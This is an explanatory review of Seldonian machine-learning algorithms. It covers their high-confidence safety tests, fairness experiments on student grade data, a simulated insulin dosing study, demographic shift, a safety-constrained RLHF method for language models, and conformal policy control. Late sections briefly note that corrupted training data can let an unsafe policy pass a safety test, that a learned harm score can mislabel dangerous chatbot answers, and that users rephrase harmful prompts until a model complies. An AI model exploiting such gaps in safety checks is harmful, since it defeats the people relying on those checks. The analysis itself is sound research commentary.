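$$\hat{\mu}_1 + 2\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}_1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,n_2-1} \le 0$$

where $\hat{\mu}_1$ and $\hat{\sigma}_1$ are the average and standard deviation of the estimates of $g$ in the candidate data, $n_2$ is the number of estimates the safety test will have, and $t$ is the multiplier from Student's t. The safety test uses the same formula on its own data, but without the 2. The doubling is there because a line chosen for looking good on one set of data tends to look worse on the next. In this example it leaves room for an estimated gap of only about 0.014, which costs some accuracy but makes a pass more likely.

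The UMass Amherst group's tutorial, *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, calls this doubling "a hack". The guarantee still holds because the safety test is valid for any candidate chosen without looking at the safety data. The candidate could come from a neural network or even a guess. A poor candidate only makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found.

Returning No Solution Found is harmless when an existing policy can stay in place, such as a patient's current insulin calculator. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems where someone has to make a new decision with nothing to fall back on. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy every constraint, so the designer has to give that outcome a low value in $f$.

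"No Solution Found" is sometimes the right answer. Suppose the employer wants the two groups to have nearly equal mean errors and nearly equal mean predictions. A group's mean error is its mean prediction minus its mean aptitude. Because the groups' mean aptitudes differ by 2, the gap in mean error and the gap in mean prediction must also differ by 2, so no line can make both gaps small. But the employer would see the same output if the request were reasonable and there were too little data. Thomas and colleagues list how to explain the reason for the output as an open problem.

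### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

The version above is **quasi-Seldonian** because its guarantee depends on the bell-curve assumption behind Student's t. Thomas and colleagues also built a Seldonian version with Hoeffding's inequality, and ran both on the résumé problem with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.1. The quasi-Seldonian version needed around 10,000 applicants before it returned a line more than half the time, while the Seldonian version needed around 300,000. In 200 trials at each data size, the Seldonian version never returned a line with too large a gap, and the quasi-Seldonian version did so less than 5% of the time.

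The group mostly uses quasi-Seldonian algorithms because they need a thirtieth of the data. Their approximation is good for averages of thousands of ordinary prediction errors, but not for rare harms in small samples. Users may not know which assumptions they rely on, so Thomas and colleagues want designers to state them. They also say designers shouldn't call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring it suitable only for data that fit its assumptions, since real data won't fit exactly. That seems sensible, because otherwise a hospital could learn very little from the label.

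### Is the framework new?

Most of the ingredients are old. Chance-constrained programming, which dates from the 1950s, also limits the probability of breaking a constraint:

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta, W) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With chance constraints, the solution $\theta$ is fixed and the randomness comes from future conditions $W$, such as the surroundings a robot will meet. The user normally has to know how likely each condition is. In the Seldonian problem, the randomness comes from the training data, and the user doesn't need to know their distribution. Some later variants of chance constraints also relax this requirement, but Thomas and colleagues know of none that could handle the résumé problem.

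Probably-approximately-correct learning, a standard theory of how well a program's results carry over to new data, is more closely related to the Seldonian approach. It also gives guarantees that hold with high probability over the data set, and Thomas and colleagues call their own guarantees "similar in spirit". Its guarantees usually concern prediction error, whereas a Seldonian user can choose what to limit. Careful practitioners have long tested programs on held-out data, and the safety test adds a confidence bound and a rule against trying again on the same data.

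The paper's supplement says that it would be surprising if nobody had already built algorithms that fit the framework. It gives several examples, including the group's own 2015 work and a method for tuning robot controllers that other researchers developed independently. It also says that most existing machine learning algorithms can be seen as instances. This follows from the definition, which allows zero constraints, so the word "Seldonian" is informative only once someone has stated the constraints. The paper claims novelty for the general formulation, in which a designer should build the algorithm before knowing which harm the user will name and still guarantee the limit. This claim seems fair to me, and more modest than claiming to have invented a new kind of statistics.

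Others have taken up the approach. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) adapts it to agents that have to work together without harming each other.

### Does the burden move to the designer?

Thomas and his coauthors argue that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how its designers could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, their introduction for general readers, gives this as the main reason for the framework. Thomas told the Los Angeles Times that the resulting algorithm is "a bit more complicated, but much easier for people to use responsibly".

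In the résumé example, the employer no longer has to find out why least squares discriminates or search for the right λ. But somebody still has to choose $g$, the limit and δ, and make sure the data come from people like those the system will be used on. The paper's discussion of diabetes shows how hard choosing $g$ can be. Thomas and colleagues leave practitioners to decide questions such as whether the constraint should count every minute of low blood sugar equally or weight it by severity, and whether a slight increase in mild lows is acceptable if high blood sugar falls a lot. So the framework moves much of the statistical work to the designer but leaves the medical and moral judgments with the user, where they probably belong.

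Public dispute over this seems to have been slight, although UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* also lists coverage in Wired and The Economist. The Los Angeles Times headline referred to disagreement among scientists, but the article named only one critic, Leo Anthony Celi, who wanted machine learning experts to stay involved throughout. Even he said the work would be valuable if it led to more discussion.

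### Can users write down the harm they mean?

For many kinds of unfairness they can. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, present free software that includes a general Seldonian algorithm, a library for comparing it with ordinary methods, and a graphical interface for building constraints. Thomas is a coauthor and Brunskill is not. To require that a lender approve men and women at similar rates, a user would assemble

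`abs((PR | [Male]) - (PR | [Female])) - 0.15 <= 0`

where PR is the positive rate, here the share of applicants approved. The user also sets δ. According to UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the software works with models that have a fixed set of adjustable numbers, such as neural networks, but not with random forests.

Physical harm is harder to express. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger during a match. Hoag and colleagues use this case to show that a non-expert may recognize a harm immediately but be unable to write a formula for it in terms of a robot's movements. They say the toolkit should still let users rule out such behavior.

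The group's answer is to let users label outcomes. A doctor looks through a patient's records and marks the days with dangerously low blood sugar. Each marked day scores −1 and every other day 0, and the constraint is

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \theta_0] - \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \theta]$$

where $r'$ is this score, $\theta_0$ the old policy and $\theta$ the new one. If the old policy has bad days 4% of the time and the new one 3%, $g$ is −0.04 + 0.03 = −0.01, so the new policy is acceptable. The doctor doesn't need to know which settings of the calculator cause the lows.

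Labels work well for harms that are common enough to appear in the data, but a broken finger is too rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one game in 10,000 would take about 30,000 games without an injury, even if the data came from the new policy itself. The constraint also only requires the new policy to be no worse than the old one, so the new policy can still be dangerous if the old one was.

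A system can also obey a constraint and still behave badly. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London raised this problem in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools*, when discussing Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks for training agents under constraints. He pointed out that a self-driving car told to avoid collisions could still drive two centimeters from other cars, and that such an approach needs "a lot of rules". Cook wasn't discussing Seldonian algorithms, but the point applies to them too. A passenger could add a minimum distance as a second constraint, but would have to think of it first.

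## How well do the guarantees hold in experiments and outside them?

The résumé example was invented, but Thomas and colleagues also tested their algorithms on real student records and on a simulated diabetes patient. The algorithms stayed within their limits in all these tests, though some tests were much stricter than others.

### Predicting university grades

The records cover 43,303 students in Brazil. Each record gives the student's sex, scores on nine entrance exams, and average grade over the first three semesters on a scale from 0 to 4. The task was to predict this average from the exam scores. The constraint limited the gap between the mean errors for women and men to 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

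| Method | Mean error for women minus mean error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression, weak penalty on the gap (λ = 0.1) | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, strong penalty (λ = 1) | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, weak penalty | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian, strong penalty | 0.01 |

The ordinary methods predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men, so a university that used them to filter applicants would have turned away women who went on to do well. The quasi-Seldonian versions nearly removed the gap, but their squared error was slightly higher. Thomas and colleagues warn that the result does not mean the predictions were better for everyone.

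The strong penalty also kept the result under the limit, so an ordinary method can work if it is well tuned. But the weak penalty barely helped, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm gave an acceptable result with either penalty.

We can learn very little about δ from this experiment. For each student, the researchers trained every method on the other 43,302 and then predicted the grade of the one left out. Any two of these training sets share all but one of their students, so the algorithm must have produced almost the same formula each time. It returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but these are closer to one trial than to 43,303 independent ones. Measuring δ requires many separate data sets.

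### Five definitions of fairness

The classification test comes much closer to this. Thomas and colleagues used the same records to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from other researchers.

| Definition | What has to be similar for women and men | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
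| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | 15 percentage points |
| Equal opportunity | Share of successful students wrongly predicted to fall short | 20 points |
| Predictive equality | Share of other students wrongly predicted to succeed | 20 points |
| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates | 35 points |

The experiment used 250 trials for each amount of data. Each trial trained the classifiers on a new random sample of students and tested them on a larger sample of the remaining students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Ordinary classifiers usually broke it, regardless of how much data they had.

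The researchers also ran Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods for training fair classifiers. Each gave unfair results under at least one of the five definitions of fairness, though this comparison is a little harsh because neither was built for all five. Both also failed on their own definitions when the samples were small, which is better evidence for the Seldonian approach. Both methods always return a classifier, even when there is too little data to tell whether it is fair. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a Seldonian algorithm could use Fairlearn as a component and reject its unfair results.

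The Seldonian algorithms often returned No Solution Found on small samples, and some of the classifiers they returned were less accurate. With enough data, they were about as accurate as the best alternatives. The tolerances were also fairly loose. A classifier that predicted success for 60% of men and 46% of women would satisfy demographic parity as defined here.

### The simulated insulin patient

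The diabetes test used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in early testing. The main patient was one of its ten virtual adults, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Before each meal, a calculator set the insulin dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - 108}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

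Blood sugar is in milligrams per deciliter, with a target of 108, and carbohydrate is in grams. $CF$ is the drop in blood sugar expected from one unit of insulin, and $CR$ is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Both need tuning for each person. With $CF$ = 12 and $CR$ = 10, a virtual patient with a blood sugar of 120 and a 60-gram meal gets 1 unit to correct the blood sugar and 6 units for the meal, or 7 in total. Lowering $CR$ to 8.5 raises the dose to about 8.1. For this patient, values of $CR$ near 10 worked well and values near 8.5 caused frequent low blood sugar.

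The researchers assumed that a doctor had chosen a range of 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$. Each day the simulation drew a random pair of settings from these ranges. The algorithm could then switch to any of 27 candidates, each of which draws its daily pair from a region covering a quarter of the original one.

This design is the main reason the test needed months of data instead of millennia. The settings stay fixed all day, so each day has a single weight instead of a product of many. The weight is 4 if the day's settings fell inside the candidate's region and 0 otherwise. The paper's version of importance sampling rescales these weights, so it averages the days that fell inside the region. After 60 days, each candidate has about 15 days of evidence. The researchers reduced the noise further with predictions from a model of a similar patient. The best settings for that model would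 have caused frequent low blood sugar in the patient being tested, so the model was useful for reducing noise but not for choosing doses.

The return penalized every minute away from the target by the square of the distance, and doubled the penalty below the target. The constraint applied only to the penalty for lows, which could not exceed its average under the doctor's original ranges. The algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the same data, so it divided δ = 0.05 by 28 to allow for one bound for each candidate and one for the original ranges.

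Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five months. It never returned a policy that increased the penalty for low blood sugar. The comparison method chose the candidate policy with the best predicted return. With little data, it often made lows worse, even though the return penalized them.

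After about 75 days, the comparison method made low blood sugar worse less than 5% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at around the same point. So the safety test caused little delay, and it mainly helped by blocking bad changes in the first two months or so. The comparison method doesn't show when that dangerous period is over.

With zero failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, well below the permitted 5%. The result is weaker evidence about policies returned from very little data, because many trials with that little data ended in No Solution Found and counted as safe.

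### Other constraints and other patients

The new policies reduced low blood sugar but increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the constraint did not limit it. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. They checked all 27 candidates and confirmed that each would have either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the expected return. When they used a worse starting range, in which both low and high blood sugar were common, the algorithm reduced both.

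They then repeated the tests on all ten virtual adults with four different constraints. The observed failure rate stayed well below 5% for every patient and constraint. Under the constraint on high blood sugar, the algorithm typically returned no solution for eight of the ten patients. Each test had only 32 trials, and even zero failures in that many trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 9%. The consistency across patients is therefore more convincing than any single result.

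I think the baseline is a bigger limitation. The guarantee compares a new policy with random draws from the doctor's original ranges, which deliberately included dangerous settings. A real patient would have to use those randomly drawn settings for months while data was collected, and the algorithm does nothing to limit harm during that time. Some variation is unavoidable. A careful doctor would probably allow much less, but then the differences between candidates would be smaller and take longer to detect.

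### Has anyone used these algorithms on real decisions?

Thomas and colleagues warn against using their insulin algorithm as it is. Their calculator doesn't account for insulin still in the body from earlier doses, and their simulation leaves out exercise. They recommend further simulations, with the exact calculator and constraints that doctors intend to use, before any clinical trial. They also acknowledge that insulin systems based on conventional control theory have had strong clinical success, which reinforcement learning has not matched.

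UMass Amherst's overview lists later tests from a 2019 paper by Blossom Metevier, Brunskill, Thomas and others, which used real data about loan repayment, repeat offending and an online tutorial. The overview names no hospital, lender or court that uses a Seldonian algorithm.

### When the population changes

In all of these tests, the training data and the later cases came from the same population. A university that starts recruiting in a new region would break that assumption. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), which Thomas coauthored without Brunskill, studied the case where some groups become more or less common after training.

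Suppose a classifier favors men over women by 2 percentage points among students of one race and by 12 points among students of another. If the second group makes up 10% of both sexes, the overall gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 points, which is within a limit of 5. If that group grows to 50% of both sexes, the gap rises to 7 points and exceeds the limit, although the classifier hasn't changed.

The remedy is to compute the safety test's bound for the future population. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the user has to supply the future group proportions, either exactly or as a range. One way to use exact proportions is to reweight the safety data, which in this example means counting each student from the first group 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and each from the second 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. By the rule of thumb for importance sampling, the test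 would then need about 2.8 times as much data. If the user instead gives a range of 10% to 50% for the second group's share, the algorithm has to assume the worst case, so it would reject this classifier even if the population never changed.

Giguere and colleagues tested a version based on Student's t on university entrance exam data and found that its models stayed fair after such a shift, while those from existing methods did not. In the related dissertation, *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) reports that standard Seldonian algorithms lost their guarantee when the racial mix of students changed, even though the constraint concerned sex. The new algorithms kept the guarantee, but they generally lost some accuracy and needed more data. The dissertation also covers more general changes in the population.

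These methods help when a user can predict roughly how the population will change, but the guarantees no longer apply if the user gives too narrow a range. Reweighting also can't correct false records, and researchers have found that someone who corrupts enough of the data can make an unsafe policy pass a safety test.

### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025), which Thomas also coauthored, applied the Seldonian approach to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness, then trains the model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The new method makes that limit stricter during training and adds a safety test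 on prompts held back from training.

The harm score comes from a second model, which learns from pairs of answers. If $C(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model assumes

$$\Pr(y \text{ is judged more harmful than } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(x,y) - C(x,y'))}}$$

In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero on the average score. All 30 models passed the safety test and were also safe by the same score on a large separate data set. Zero failures in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the permitted 10%. But none of the models was unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety test would catch one that was.

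In single runs on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new one met −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. On a third model, also with 3 billion parameters, the new method again had better learned scores.

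The guarantee covers the learned score, which can differ from actual harm. If the second model gives a dangerous answer a low score, the safety test counts that answer as safe. The limit also applies to the average score, not to each answer. If 99 answers score −1 and one terrible answer scores 50, the average is −0.49 and the model being tested still passes.

The zero point is also a problem because the formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgments equally well but could turn a passing model into a failing one. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push scores up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so it is hard to say what a limit of zero means.

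They also acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the prompts stay the same after release. Users may rephrase a harmful request until the model answers it, and a chatbot is much more likely to face such deliberate pressure than a grade predictor.

### Conformal policy control

A different group has proposed a way to adjust a risky policy instead of rejecting it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi_t$ that may be better but is untested. They combine the two by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

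$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 60% of the time. With β = 2, each action's probability is capped at twice its probability under the safe policy, so the risky action drops from 60% to 20%. The other action stays at 40%, since its cap is 180%. Rescaling the two to total 100% gives the risky action a probability of 33%. The method gradually increases β and stops before the estimated harm exceeds the user's limit α. It estimates harm by reweighting data from earlier policies.

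The guarantee also differs from the Seldonian one. It limits the expected harm averaged over all the data sets the user might have drawn, apart from a small term for how much the choice of β depends on any single data point. A Seldonian algorithm limits how often the harm rate of the returned policy is too high. Neither guarantee implies the other, as two invented procedures with a 10% limit on harm show:

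| Harm rate of the resulting policy | Average harm | Average at most 10%? | Over 10% in at most 5% of runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in nine runs out of ten, 50% in the tenth | 9.5% | Yes | No |
| 10% in 19 runs out of 20, 100% in the twentieth | 14.5% | No | Yes |

I would usually prefer the Seldonian guarantee for one hospital choosing one policy, because an average over data sets the hospital never collected does little to reassure its patients. A company that recalibrates thousands of systems might reasonably care more about the average.

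Prinster and colleagues kept constraint violations at the 20% target while choosing training examples from three data sets. They also had a small language model propose sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without a limit, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. Capping the share somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. An unusable sequence harms nobody here, so these results are better evidence of efficiency than of safety in medicine. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate, so in practice the guarantee is approximate, much like a quasi-Seldonian one.

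Prinster and colleagues argue that Seldonian algorithms can certify their own solutions but can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. This is partly right. A safety test can check anyone's model, but it rejects a model that fails, while conformal policy control can still use a more cautious version of it. The 2015 Seldonian policy improvement algorithm already used a somewhat similar idea, though, by searching mixtures of the old policy and a new one.
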